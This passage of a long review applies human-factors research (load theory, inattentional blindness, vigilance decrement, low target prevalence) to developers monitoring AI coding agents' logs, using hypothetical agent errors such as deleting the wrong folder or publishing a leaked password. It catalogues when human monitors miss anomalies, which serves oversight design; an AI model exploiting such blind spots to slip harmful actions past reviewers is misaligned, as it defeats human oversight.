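Benoni and Tsal object more broadly that researchers often identify load by the effect it is supposed to explain. In Lavie and Cox's experiment, going from one letter to four slowed people down without reducing interference. Lavie and Cox concluded that four letters had not exceeded capacity, but they could have counted the result against the theory. In Lavie and Robertson's study of neglect, going from two items to three did not slow people down but reduced interference by almost 200 milliseconds, and Lavie and Robertson treated three items as high load. Across the two studies, slower responses were neither sufficient nor necessary for load to be classed as high.

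Some distractors still interfere under high load. When famous faces do so during a hard search, researchers tend to conclude that faces are special, but they could equally conclude that the theory is wrong or that the search was not hard enough.

The load explanation separates kinds of difficulty that overlap. Benoni and Tsal note that Luria and Vogel recorded an electrical brain signal that grows with the number of items held in memory, and that it was larger when a search display contained more letters. Asking people to respond only to red squares, instead of anything red, also gives them more to remember. In *Controlling for dilution while manipulating load* (2012), Benoni and Tsal held dilution constant and found that a harder search and a degraded display both increased interference. They concluded that both are aspects of ordinary task difficulty. This conflicts with Lavie and de Fockert's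 view that a faint target and a crowded search make different demands.

If an agent prints four short commands a second, almost all of which list files or run a test, it is unclear whether the log is high-load. The number of items suggests that it is, but each one takes only a glance to judge. A developer who is also keeping a mental tally of the folders the agent has touched is under cognitive load too. If an experimenter plants a wrong deletion in the log, a supporter of load theory can explain either result, by saying that the log exceeded developers' capacity if most of them miss the deletion, or that they had capacity to spare if most catch it.

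The experimenter has to decide which log imposes more perceptual load before anyone sees the planted deletion. One way is to give a separate group a fast log and a slow one, both without anomalies, and measure how well they do the assigned task. This could show that the fast log is harder, but not that the difficulty is perceptual. The two logs should therefore differ in only one respect, such as the number of similar commands. A further condition should make the slow log equally hard in another way, perhaps by giving people digits to remember. Load theory predicts that detection sensitivity (d′) will fall with the extra commands but not with the digits, so a different result could count against it.

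### Rearranging letters in the head

In 2007, Fougnie and Marois compared two levels of mental work and got results that are hard to reconcile with load theory. Participants heard five consonants through headphones. One group only had to remember them in order, while the other had to put them into alphabetical order. The screen showed only a dot to look at. On one trial, half a second after the letters ended, a white clover shape appeared away from the dot for 60 milliseconds. Fougnie and Marois counted people as having seen it only if they reported something unusual and picked the correct quarter of the screen. Of the people remembering the letters, 35% missed the clover, compared with 68% of those rearranging them.

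Rearranging letters is harder than remembering them, so Fougnie and Marois tested whether difficulty alone could explain the result. They gave the rearranging group only four letters, which brought the two groups' memory scores close together (87% and 90%). The rearranging group still missed the clover more often (61% versus 28%), though each group had only 18 people. In another experiment, the clover appeared seven and a half seconds after the letters, when people had finished rearranging. The groups then missed it equally often, although the rearranging group still did worse on the memory test.

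If these misses were failures to see, the second prediction, that cognitive load does not lower a monitor's sensitivity, is wrong in its simplest form. The participants had almost nothing to look at, so their perceptual load was minimal. A defender of load theory can reply that showing each person one unexpected clover cannot distinguish lower sensitivity from reluctance to report. When participants knew to look for the clover, the difference between the groups disappeared in the original experiment, though not in the one that matched the groups' memory scores. Macdonald and Lavie measured sensitivity (d′) and found no effect of memory load, but their participants were holding information in memory rather than rearranging it.

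The prediction is safest when applied only to monitors who are passively remembering information. A developer who is working out the order in which the agent should have run its steps may miss a wrong command even on a nearly empty screen. This risk may be brief, since it disappeared in the experiment once people finished rearranging the letters.

### Expectations and time on the screen

People's expectations also change the effect of load. In *Attention Set for Number*, White and Aimola Davies (2008) ran six experiments in which people named letters and a cue influenced how many they expected. People were most likely to miss an unexpected event when they saw exactly as many letters as they expected. This expectation affected detection at moderate and high load but not at low load. White and Aimola Davies suggest that people stop processing the display once they have found everything they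 were looking for. A developer who expects an agent to change three files may likewise stop looking after finding three changes and miss a fourth action on the same screen.

Expecting a hard task may also matter. Benoni describes a 2024 study by Eayrs and colleagues that mixed easy, intermediate and hard searches and gave a cue before each one. Interference fell under high load only when people expected a hard search and had just done one. Theeuwes and colleagues had earlier found that mixing easy and hard trials removed the difference in interference between them. Under load theory, a hard search should use up capacity whatever people expect, so these results are hard for the theory to explain. But Cartwright-Finch's participants missed the square more often on hard trials even when easy and hard trials came in random order, so expectation does not explain everything.

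Most of these displays disappear almost at once, whereas a log stays visible. Roper and Vecera (2013), in *Response terminated displays unload selective attention*, left the letters on the screen until people responded, and the distractor interfered even under high load. This result depended on how long the task letters stayed visible, not on how long the distractor did. Roper and Vecera think part of the load effect arises because people struggle to get briefly displayed letters into short-term memory in time. Benoni also describes work by Lleras and colleagues, who lengthened the display from 100 to 200 milliseconds and found that high load then increased interference from irrelevant pictures.

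Interference shows that people are taking in things outside their task, so a log that stays still may be much safer than the experiments with flashed displays suggest. Lines that scroll away before the developer finishes reading them are closer to the laboratory conditions.

### Width, salience and inference

Several accounts explain the letter-search results without assuming that capacity runs out. One is that people narrow their attention to a small area for a hard search and leave it wide for an easy one, so a distractor outside the narrow area has little effect. Linnell and Caparos found that attention was more tightly focused under high perceptual load, but only when people had cognitive resources free. According to *Early and Late Selection* (Makovski, Humphreys and Hommel, 2014), Linnell and Caparos suggested that a harder task has this effect by getting people more engaged. If so,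 a bored or preoccupied developer might not focus more tightly when the log gets busy.

Other researchers give more weight to salience, or how much an item stands out. Eltiti and colleagues made some letters appear suddenly and revealed others by removing parts of a shape already on the screen, which is less eye-catching. When only the distractor appeared suddenly, it interfered even under high load, and when only the target did, people ignored the distractor even under low load. On this account, a monitor may miss a wrong command that looks like all the others even in a quiet log, but could notice a flashing one in a busy log.

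Dayan (2008), in *Load and Attentional Bayes*, offers a mathematical account based on Bayesian inference, which weights evidence by its reliability. Some neurons in the visual system respond to a small patch of the scene, and others to a large one. Readings from the large patches carry information about the target, but the distractor also affects them. In a sparse display they are still useful, so someone making the best use of the evidence will rely on them, and the distractor will influence the answer. Nearby letters make the large-patch readings noisy, so the same person should then rely on the small patches, which the distractor does not reach.

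A simplified version shows how large the change can be. Suppose there is one reading from a small patch, with noise of standard deviation s, and one from a large patch, with noise of standard deviation L. If the two are independent, the best estimate of the target gives the large patch a weight of

w = (1/L²) / (1/s² + 1/L²).

If s and L are both 1, w is 0.5. If neighbouring letters raise L to 3 while s stays at 1, w falls to 0.1. The distractor loses four-fifths of its influence, even though capacity has not run out and the observer has not chosen to ignore it.

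Dayan's full model gathers evidence until it is 90% certain of the target. In simulations, a conflicting distractor slowed the model under low load and hardly at all under high load. A faint target increased the distractor's influence, as Lavie and de Fockert had found, because the large-patch readings were then worth using. These results depend on Dayan's assumption that neighbouring letters add a lot of noise to the large patches and none to the small ones. The model also has a small patch over the distractor itself, which stays just as clear under high load. The model therefore explains why people stop responding to a distractor, but not why they miss a squiggle they have been told to report.

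### What a designer can rely on

A designer of monitoring tools can safely assume that people miss more of what is around them while making a fine visual judgment. This happens even when the easy and hard tasks use the same display, and the effect also occurs, though it is smaller, when the missed event is a sound. None of the rival explanations gives a reason to doubt this result. The claim that people miss things because a fixed capacity runs out is much less certain, so a designer should not assume that monitoring is safe below some number of commands per minute.

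An easy task may not leave the developer free to notice everything else. Johnson and colleagues found that people who knew where to look ignored the distractor even under low load. A tool that highlights the line awaiting approval may make the approval easier but draw the developer's attention away from the line below it.

Some changes make sense under most of these accounts. Removing routine output from the screen reduces both the amount to search and any dilution. Pausing the log gives people time to read it. If developers check for unauthorised actions in a separate pass, after judging whether the code is correct, those actions become the target and the two tasks no longer compete. The extra pass takes time. To test whether it is worthwhile, a designer could have developers review some logs in one pass and others in two, with the same wrong deletions planted in both, and compare catches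 and false alarms.

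## Drivers, radiologists and camera operators

Outside the laboratory, people can look wherever they like, so it is harder to explain why they miss something. Suppose a driver edging between two parked cars fails to notice a pedestrian on the pavement. According to load theory, judging the gap may have used up the capacity needed to perceive the pedestrian. But the driver may never have looked at the pavement, or may have looked straight at the pedestrian while watching only for wing mirrors.

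A developer can miss a wrong command for the same reasons, and each reason calls for a different remedy. Slowing the log helps a developer who has too much to process. If the developer is watching a different window, it helps to show the command there. Neither change helps much if the developer is looking for failed tests and hasn't thought about deletions.

### Judging a gap from behind the wheel

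Murphy and Greene (2016), in *Perceptual Load Induces Inattentional Blindness in Drivers*, adapted the laboratory method to a driving simulator. They had 42 drivers judge whether their car would fit between two parked vehicles. Saryazdi, Bak and Campos (2019), in *Inattentional Blindness During Driving in Younger and Older Adults*, explain that the answer was obvious under low load, while under high load the gap was close to the width of the car. Drivers under high load were less likely to notice an unexpected pedestrian or animal at the side of the road. Dilution is an unlikely explanation for this difference, because Murphy and Greene raised the load by making the judgment finer rather than by adding objects to the road.

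*High perceptual load causes inattentional blindness and deafness in drivers* (2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that load made drivers less aware of things that mattered for safety, including pedestrians and the sound of a car horn. Pedestrians are irrelevant to judging the width of a gap but matter to driving, so load reduced awareness even of events that were important to the wider job. Settling the third prediction, that load affects events outside the assigned task more than named targets, would also require a group of drivers told to look out for pedestrians.

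Listening can also impose perceptual load. In *The Elephant in the Road* (2017), people drove while following traffic updates on the radio. When the updates imposed a high load, drivers were much less aware of an unexpected animal and of ordinary things such as billboards and other vehicles. They also reacted more slowly to hazards, kept to their lane less well and had more collisions.

Reluctance to report something cannot explain a collision. However, a driver who reacts slowly may have seen the hazard and been slow to brake. The share of drivers who noticed an animal is a hit rate, with no false-alarm rate to compare it with. These studies therefore support the first prediction, that load lowers sensitivity, less directly than the squiggle experiments did.

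*Load theory behind the wheel* (Murphy, 2017) repeated the basic result while varying perceptual load more realistically. Murphy also gave drivers verbal or visual material to hold in memory, and found that a heavier memory load made them less likely to miss an unexpected object. This supports the second prediction, that cognitive load does not reduce what people perceive. But Saryazdi and colleagues cite driving studies in which cognitive load increased misses. They count talking and navigating as sources of cognitive load, but a driver who is navigating may also have to search for signs, which adds perceptual load. This may explain some of the disagreement.

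### Looking without seeing

None of this shows where the drivers were looking. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an outdoor experiment in which this problem is clearer. Participants ran behind a researcher and counted how often he touched his head, while three men staged a fight beside the path. In daylight, 56% noticed the fight, compared with 72% of people who had nothing to count. The counting may have used up capacity, but it also gave people a reason to keep their eyes on the researcher's head. At night, only 35% of those counting noticed the fight, probably more because of the darkness than because of attention.

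The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger difference among surgeons watching a video of an operation. Some of the surgeons counted the movements of two instruments, while the others simply watched. The video showed a forgotten swab near the edge of the picture and a stray suture in the middle.

| Surgeons' task | Noticed the swab at the edge | Noticed the suture in the middle |
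|---|---|---|
| Counting instrument movements | 3 of 39 (8%) | 35 of 39 (90%) |
| Watching only | 16 of 34 (47%) | 31 of 34 (91%) |

Counting greatly reduced detection at the edge but made no difference in the middle. The surgeons may have had little capacity left for the edge or rarely looked there. The review calls the counting a cognitive load, although following two moving instruments clearly demands perception too.

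Eye tracking can separate these explanations. In *Under High Perceptual Load, Observers Look but Do Not See* (2017), 72 people watched a video of a theft with either high or low perceptual load, then tried to pick out the thief and a witness from photographs. High load made them worse at identifying the witness, who was peripheral to the action, but not the thief. Yet load did not affect how soon, how many times or for how long in total they looked at the witness.

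Looking elsewhere therefore does not explain why viewers under high load were worse at identifying the witness. The difference between the witness and the thief also resembles the third prediction, since load impaired recognition of the person outside the main action. But a line-up tests memory, and a viewer who fails it may still have noticed that a witness was there. The result would be stronger if viewers had been asked to report the witness during the video.

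Pugnaghi and colleagues put unexpected items around the point where people were looking. Participants kept their eyes on a small cross amid a block of letters and judged whether a number on a surrounding circle was smaller or larger than five. When the number appeared, half of the letters also turned into numbers. Only 11 of the 80 people in the first experiment said they had noticed. Numbers in the block that conflicted with the right answer still slowed the responses of those who hadn't noticed, by about 8 milliseconds under low load and 9 under high load.

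Load theory would predict less of this slowing under high load. The high-load task was harder, since it added about 100 milliseconds to response times, but the unnoticed numbers still had an effect. Such an effect is little help to a monitor, who has to notice an anomaly before reporting it.

### The gorilla in the lung scan

Radiologists train for years to spot small abnormalities, which makes them a good test of whether expertise protects people from missing things. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. Each scan had 100 to 500 images, with an average of about ten nodules per scan. In the last scan, the researchers added a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not report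 it. All 25 people without medical training who did the same search also missed it.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* reports that the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and that eye tracking showed 12 of them had looked directly at it. Looking in the wrong place could therefore explain at most eight of the misses.

This is better evidence for an effect of attentional set than for an effect of load. The radiologists were looking for small, bright spots, and the gorilla was large and dark. Load may have contributed, because searching hundreds of images for nodules is demanding. But the experiment had no easier search for comparison, so we can't tell whether it did.

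Hults and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment that isolates the effect of attentional set more cleanly. People tracked either the black or the white shapes moving around a screen, and a grey shape appeared unexpectedly. People tracking black shapes were more likely to notice a dark grey shape than a light grey one, and the pattern reversed for people tracking white shapes. The difference therefore depended on what people were looking for, not on one shade being easier to see.

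Later studies have repeated the gorilla result, though they have some weaknesses. In the largest, which Hults and colleagues also review, 699 anaesthetists and trainees worked through five simulated cases online, and the last included an X-ray with a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart. Only 34 (4.9%) reported it, and experienced doctors did no better than beginners. But at the end the researchers asked only whether people had any comments on the case, so some doctors may have seen an odd shape and not thought it worth mentioning.

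Radiologists also miss real disease, which matters more than missing a gorilla. In another study in the review, 50 radiologists searched for lung nodules in scans, the last of which also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Of these radiologists, 66% did not report the mass and 30% did not report the swollen nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall and the radiologists were searching inside it, so they may have missed it partly because of where they were looking, and not only because they were looking for nodules. Even so, they reported these findings far more often than radiologists reported the gorilla, perhaps because the findings mattered medically.

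A study by Garg and colleagues shows how much instructions can matter. Sixty patients had known lesions on their MRI scans. Neuroradiologists doing a routine reading found lesions in 39 of them (65%). Two radiologists who had been told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the same 60 patients (about 93%). Because all of the patients had lesions, the study cannot show whether the two radiologists were more sensitive or just readier to report a doubtful spot.

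Naming something does not always make such a difference. Another group of doctors looked at abdominal scans after hearing that the patients would donate either a liver or a kidney. They searched that organ more thoroughly but were not significantly better at finding abnormalities in it. On average they found 1.76 of the four abnormalities. Hults and colleagues suggest that looking for incidental findings is a normal part of a radiologist's job, so the doctors may have been checking both organs anyway.

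Extra guidance on a screen can make people less likely to notice anomalies. In one small study, surgeons steered a camera through a model of the nose and sinuses, some with an overlay that outlined important structures. The overlay improved their steering, but only one of the 15 surgeons who used it noticed a stray screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who worked without it. The surgeons who only watched the operation video noticed about as much with an overlay as without. They had no equipment to handle, so the demands of using the guidance may have mattered more than the lines on the screen. An interface that outlines an agent's plan over its log could similarly make a developer miss anomalies if the developer has to keep working with the outline.

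### A pirate on the security camera

Security-camera operators' work is very close to monitoring an agent, because they must report behaviour that should not be there. In *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness*, Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014) tested 84 soldiers who regularly watched camera footage and 87 civilians who never had. They asked everyone to describe aloud, as if to a colleague at the scene, anything that might threaten security.

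The footage showed an alley where people argued, appeared to make a drug deal and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman walked into the background. In one version she put down a suspicious parcel, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate with a parrot on her shoulder. She was visible for nine seconds and looked straight at the camera. In a pilot test, all 20 people told to look for her saw her.

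When Näsholm and colleagues questioned participants afterwards, 66% could not describe her correctly. The researchers also checked the live commentaries and made a more lenient count of misses, which excluded participants who mentioned any person in the background.

| Evidence used | Missed the woman with the parcel | Missed the pirate |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, correct description required | 55% | 79% |
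| Questionnaire, any mention accepted | 24% | 54% |
| Live commentary, correct description required | 70% | 89% |
| Live commentary, any mention accepted | 54% | 60% |

People were more likely to miss the pirate, which had nothing to do with security, than the woman with the parcel, though the difference was not significant when the commentaries were scored leniently. Relevance may not be the only reason, since the woman also bent down and stood up again, and this extra movement may have caught people's attention. Näsholm and colleagues doubt that the movement explains much, because in the original gorilla experiment people were about as likely to notice the gorilla whether it thumped its chest or just walked through.

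Forgetting doesn't explain the misses. If people had seen the woman and then forgotten her, they should have mentioned her more often in the live commentary than in the questionnaire, but they mentioned her less often. Describing the argument may have left them little time to mention anything else. The lenient counts show another kind of failure, in which people saw someone but not what mattered about her, as when one participant described a man with a saxophone.

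Participants often failed to report even the parcel, although they had been told to report anything suspicious. Most concentrated on the more obvious trouble. Similarly, radiologists who find one abnormality can become less likely to find another. A conspicuous test failure could likewise distract a developer from noticing that an agent is deleting the wrong folder.

The soldiers did no better overall than the civilians. They missed the parcel 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the civilians, and the pirate 76% of the time, compared with 81%. Neither difference was significant. Detection also did not differ significantly between footage lasting about two minutes and footage lasting 43 minutes, although long periods of monitoring reduce detection in many other jobs.

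Experience seems to have helped in an experiment with a more obvious threat. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop* (Simons and Schlosser, 2017), police trainees and experienced officers approached a stopped car with a gun in plain view on the dashboard. According to Hults and colleagues, about 58% of the trainees and a third of the officers missed the gun. Officers may learn to check dashboards for weapons, whereas hours of watching military cameras may not prepare a soldier to notice a parcel in an alley.

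Standard tests of cognitive ability may not help employers choose people who notice unexpected objects. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 38 articles that found little link between scores on these tests and noticing such objects. They suggest adding a reviewer with a different goal, who is looking for the unexpected thing or at least expects that it might appear. For a coding agent, a second person would do the separate check for unauthorised actions.

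Näsholm and colleagues varied the relevance of the event but not the load of the main task, so their results cannot be used to test the third prediction. Showing the same parcel and pirate in a quieter scene and a busier one would test it.

### Watching several screens

All of these participants watched a single, clear picture, but Näsholm and colleagues point out that real operators often have several screens and poorer images. A developer running four agents is in a similar position, and can read only one log at a time.

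Adding screens would reduce detection even if capacity never ran out. Ignoring anything a person picks up from the corner of their eye,

hit rate = s × q,

where s is the chance that they look at the right screen while the anomaly is visible, and q is the chance that they report it if they do. On the strictest questionnaire count, people watching one screen reported the parcel 45% of the time, so if everyone looked at the alley, s is 1 and q is 0.45. Now suppose that there are four screens and the operator looks at the right one in time on only half of occasions. The hit rate falls to about 23%, although the operator is just as good at noticing the parcel when looking at it.

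Load theory implies that q can also fall if the extra screens make each glance more demanding. If q fell to 0.30 in this example, the hit rate would be 15%. Researchers could measure q separately by tracking operators' eyes and calculating the hit rate only for anomalies they had looked at. They would need to keep the instructions the same for every number of screens, because changing what operators look for also changes q. They would also need to count false alarms.

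The woman in the alley was gone after nine seconds, but a tool can make an agent wait for approval before it deletes anything. Waiting makes it more likely that the developer looks at the command in time (s), but a developer who is checking for failed tests may still not notice that the folder is the wrong one.

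## Operators supervising automated systems

Pilots and air traffic controllers increasingly watch machines do work they once did themselves. Their position resembles a developer's more than a radiologist's does, because the system they watch is carrying out a task, usually correctly. Operators who trust the system may therefore stop checking it and miss a failure, even if they have plenty of capacity and know exactly what a failure looks like.

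### A flight simulation with imperfect automation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments, using a simulated flight on a personal computer. In the first experiment, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level. Software handled a third task, monitoring four gauges for faults, but it sometimes missed them.

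An earlier account of this experiment, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives the details. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. When the software caught one, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

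One group had software whose reliability never changed. For half of this group it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, and for the other half it caught nine. A second group had software that alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. After the fourth block, the second group was catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while the first group was still catching few of them. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the researchers switched the software off without warning. The first group then detected faults better than before, but still not as well as the second group.

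In the other experiment, people only had to watch the gauges. They were very efficient at detecting the faults that the software missed, whether or not its reliability varied.

The difference between the two experiments fits load theory, since operating the joystick and managing the fuel tanks would leave less capacity for monitoring the gauges. In another part of the 1992 work, people also monitored the gauges somewhat more accurately when software took over the joystick, although this benefit faded with practice. But the three tasks were in separate windows, so participants had to look away from the gauges to do the other two, and managing fuel requires planning as well as perception. The experiments therefore show that doing other tasks makes people miss failures, but not how much of this effect is due to perceptual load.

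Load cannot explain why the two groups in the first experiment differed, because both did the same three tasks. The number of failures cannot explain it either. The software left two or seven faults per block for people to catch, an average of 4.5 in both groups. Within the group whose software never changed, people with seven faults did not do significantly better than people with two.

Parasuraman and colleagues call the result complacency. They suggest that people who see a system behave consistently decide early how good it is and stop questioning it. In this experiment, constant reliability lowered detection by as much when the software missed almost half of the faults as when it missed an eighth, so high reliability does not explain the result. "Complacency" seems an odd word for trusting software that misses almost half of the faults. Participants may instead have fallen into a routine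 of glancing at the gauges every so often, a routine that the other group's software, whose reliability varied, kept disturbing.

The researchers thought that complacency could also be a problem with automation that works more than 99% of the time, but they did not test this. Other experiments show people relying on good automation when they should not. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on course to pass too close together. The aid improved their performance when it worked, but they were better at detecting one particular conflict with no aid than with an inaccurate one.

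Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch studied more directly how operators check automation. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system with different amounts of automated help in diagnosing and repairing faults. Claudatos (2018), in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, reports that the participants with the most automated help spent the least time verifying the automation's output.

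### Controllers who only watch

In the 1990s, aviation planners proposed Free Flight, an arrangement in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other aircraft while air traffic controllers mostly watched. In 2001, Metzger and Parasuraman tested for possible drawbacks by having controllers handle simulated traffic in two roles. Controllers in the active role detected conflicts and gave instructions to resolve them, while those in the passive role only clicked a button when they detected one. Each controller performed both roles in moderate traffic, averaging 11 aircraft, and heavy traffic, averaging 17.

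The summary *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers missed about 15% of potential conflicts in moderate traffic and 65% in heavy traffic. Whether they were in control or only watching made no significant difference to how many they missed, but they flagged the others earlier when in control, on average 251 seconds ahead compared with 197. This difference came entirely from heavy traffic, where watching delayed detection by almost two minutes.

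The large rise in misses may not be due to perceptual load, because the extra aircraft also created much more work. A conflict involves two aircraft, and the number of pairs among n aircraft is n(n − 1)/2. Going from 11 aircraft to 17 raises the number of pairs from 55 to 136, so controllers had about two and a half times as many pairs to consider in the same amount of time. They may have missed more conflicts simply because they did not compare the right two aircraft in time. Controllers had also been told to look for conflicts, so the result cannot test the prediction that load mainly affects the detection of events outside the task. Someone monitoring an agent can face the same growth in pairs if one action is harmful only in combination with another, such as copying a password into a file and later publishing that file.

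The delay is harder to explain by load. Controllers who only watched had one fewer task, which should have left them more capacity, yet they noticed conflicts later. Metzger and Parasuraman suggest that controllers who give instructions build a better picture of the traffic. Workload also did not differ significantly between the two roles. The controllers were not used to aircraft flying without fixed routes, so the delay might shrink with practice.

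People may not realise they have lost this picture. Claudatos describes an experiment by Willems and Truitt in which controllers who passively watched traffic remembered less about it than controllers who managed it, but rated their own awareness just as highly. So a developer's sense that they followed what an agent did is poor evidence that they would have noticed a wrong command.

### Too little to do

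Giving busy air traffic controllers less work can help them detect conflicts between aircraft. In an experiment by Kaber and colleagues, college students managed simulated traffic. Students who had to find conflicts without automated warnings detected the most when software handled the routine transfer of aircraft to the next controller.

Claudatos analysed a simulation in which eight retired controllers had to detect conflicts, with software doing the routine tasks in some conditions. Heavier traffic significantly worsened their detection only when they did those tasks themselves, which suggests that automation protected them. Yet they were slowest to detect conflicts when traffic was lightest and software did the routine tasks, and Claudatos suggests that they may have had too little to do. With only eight people this is weak evidence, but it goes against the assumption that spare capacity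 automatically goes to whatever is on the screen.

Accident investigators have found the same problem outside simulators. An article in the air traffic safety magazine *HindSight* (2007) describes a series of incidents in which experienced controllers, working in pairs at a European control centre, let aircraft get too close together. In some cases they were handling very few aircraft, and the two involved were obvious. Light traffic therefore does not guarantee safety, but the article does not count the quiet hours that passed without incident, so it cannot show whether light traffic is more dangerous than heavy traffic. The chapter on workload in the National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997) treats both underload and overload as possible sources of error.

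Load theory is compatible with some of this, because operators may direct spare capacity away from the screen. A controller watching four aircraft may also attend to a conversation, the view from a window or their own thoughts. Similarly, a developer monitoring a log with few entries may use the spare capacity to notice a wrong command or to think about something unrelated.

### What happens during a long watch

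Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, began studying long watches during the Second World War because radar operators were missing signals. For two hours, his volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small, regular jumps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15% in about the first half hour and declined more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, count the experiments Mackworth published in 1948 as the first major laboratory studies of it.

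Mackworth's display was extremely simple, so perceptual load in Lavie's sense was low throughout. Something other than a crowded screen must have caused the decline in detection. But not every long task produces such a decline, since people did about as well with the long alley footage as with the short.

How well an observer detects anomalies depends partly on the event rate, the number of events per minute that the observer has to judge, including harmless ones. In a simulated 40-minute drive in a partly automated car, people watched for hazards that the automation might fail to handle. They did worse when they had to judge more events or watch more places, and their detection also declined as the drive went on. They reported high workload and stress, although the car was doing the driving. Watching for rare events is hard work, and supervisors are not resting while they do it.

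Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls over a watch only when events come faster than about 24 a minute and observers have to compare each one with a standard held in memory. Both conditions may hold for a developer who watches commands stream past and has to remember which folders the agent may touch. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the prediction that cognitive load does not affect sensitivity, because it implies that holding a standard in memory lowers sensitivity, though only gradually and only when events come quickly.

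Researchers now dispute whether sensitivity falls at all in many of these tasks. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) criticizes studies for relying too much on hit rates and reaction times. It cites an argument that much of the decline occurs because changes in motivation and effort make people stricter about what they report. In some cases, sensitivity stays stable while their criterion for reporting shifts.

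Experiments like Mackworth's are badly suited to distinguishing a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity, because observers in them raise so few false alarms. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) explains that when false alarms start out near zero, they have almost no room to fall, so the two look the same in the results.

Suppose an observer judges 500 harmless events in the first half of a watch and raises one false alarm, a rate of 0.2%, while catching 80% of targets. In the second half, with another 500 harmless events, they catch 60%. If they have only become stricter about what they report, and their sensitivity (d′) is still 3.7, their expected false-alarm rate is about 0.03%, or roughly one-eighth of a false alarm. If they have become less sensitive and kept the same cut-off, they should still raise about one. That difference is too small to tell the two explanations apart. Experimenters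 need tasks in which people regularly make false alarms, and so does anyone measuring how well developers review agents over an afternoon.

### Rare targets

Every experiment so far in which operators did well gave them plenty to find. The flight simulation's software left at least two faults every ten minutes. By contrast, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets, meaning the share of cases that contain one, well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

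Wolfe and colleagues first showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). The effect appears in searches for letters, driving hazards, weapons in luggage and signs of cancer, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* mentions that radiologists and security officers show it despite their training. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people miss 40% or more of targets in laboratory searches where 10% of displays or fewer contain one.

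One reason is that people become less willing to say that a target is there. This can be sensible. Let p be the share of events that are targets. To keep the average cost of errors as low as possible, an observer should report an event only if the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a target as from a harmless event, where

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

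With the bell curves of signal detection theory, this puts the cut-off at

ln(β) / d′ + d′ / 2,

measured from the average harmless event. Take an observer with a d′ of 2 who treats both errors as equally costly. If half of the events are targets, the best cut-off is 1, and the observer catches 84% of them. If 1% are targets, the best cut-off is 3.3, and the observer catches only about 10%.

Misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful, though. At 1% prevalence, the best cut-off returns to 1 if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. For the developer with one wrong deletion among 500 commands, a miss would have to be 499 times as harmful. Losing a folder of customer records could easily do more harm than 499 needless checks, so a developer who starts requiring stronger evidence before checking a command, because nothing has gone wrong for a while, may be making a serious mistake.

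People also give up sooner when they seldom find anything, and in a search of separate images they can answer "nothing there" after looking at only some of them. Stopping early lowers the chance of looking at the target at all (s in the formula for several screens), while a stricter criterion lowers the chance of reporting it once seen (q). Telling the developer to flag anything doubtful would address only the stricter criterion.

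Neither explanation seems to cover everything. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who continuously watched a moving display, with no separate images to finish early. People still missed more of the rarer targets. Becker and colleagues attribute this to activation thresholds, meaning roughly that a rare target has to build up a stronger response in observers before they notice it. A scrolling log resembles this display more than it resembles a stack of X-rays.

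Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to improve people's detection of rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered test searches among the ordinary ones, each with a known target and feedback after the response. People then missed fewer rare targets. Eye tracking showed that their attention went more readily to things that resembled the test targets, though they did not inspect more items or change their criterion for reporting a target. The benefit was mostly limited to the test targets. If a company planted fake deletions in its agents' logs to keep reviewers alert, the reviewers might get better at spotting deletions but not leaked passwords.

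### Telling load, fatigue, rarity and trust apart

Ordinary changes in how people use an agent affect several of these causes at once. Suppose an agent speeds up from 10 commands a minute to 50 but still makes one error every 20 minutes. The developer has more to read, and errors have also become rarer, falling from one command in 200 to one in 1,000. If the developer misses more errors, either change could be the cause. To study load alone, an experimenter would have to plant five times as many errors in the faster log.

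The table shows the result expected from each cause when only one thing changes. "Fatigue" here means any decline that comes from time spent watching, whatever its mechanism.

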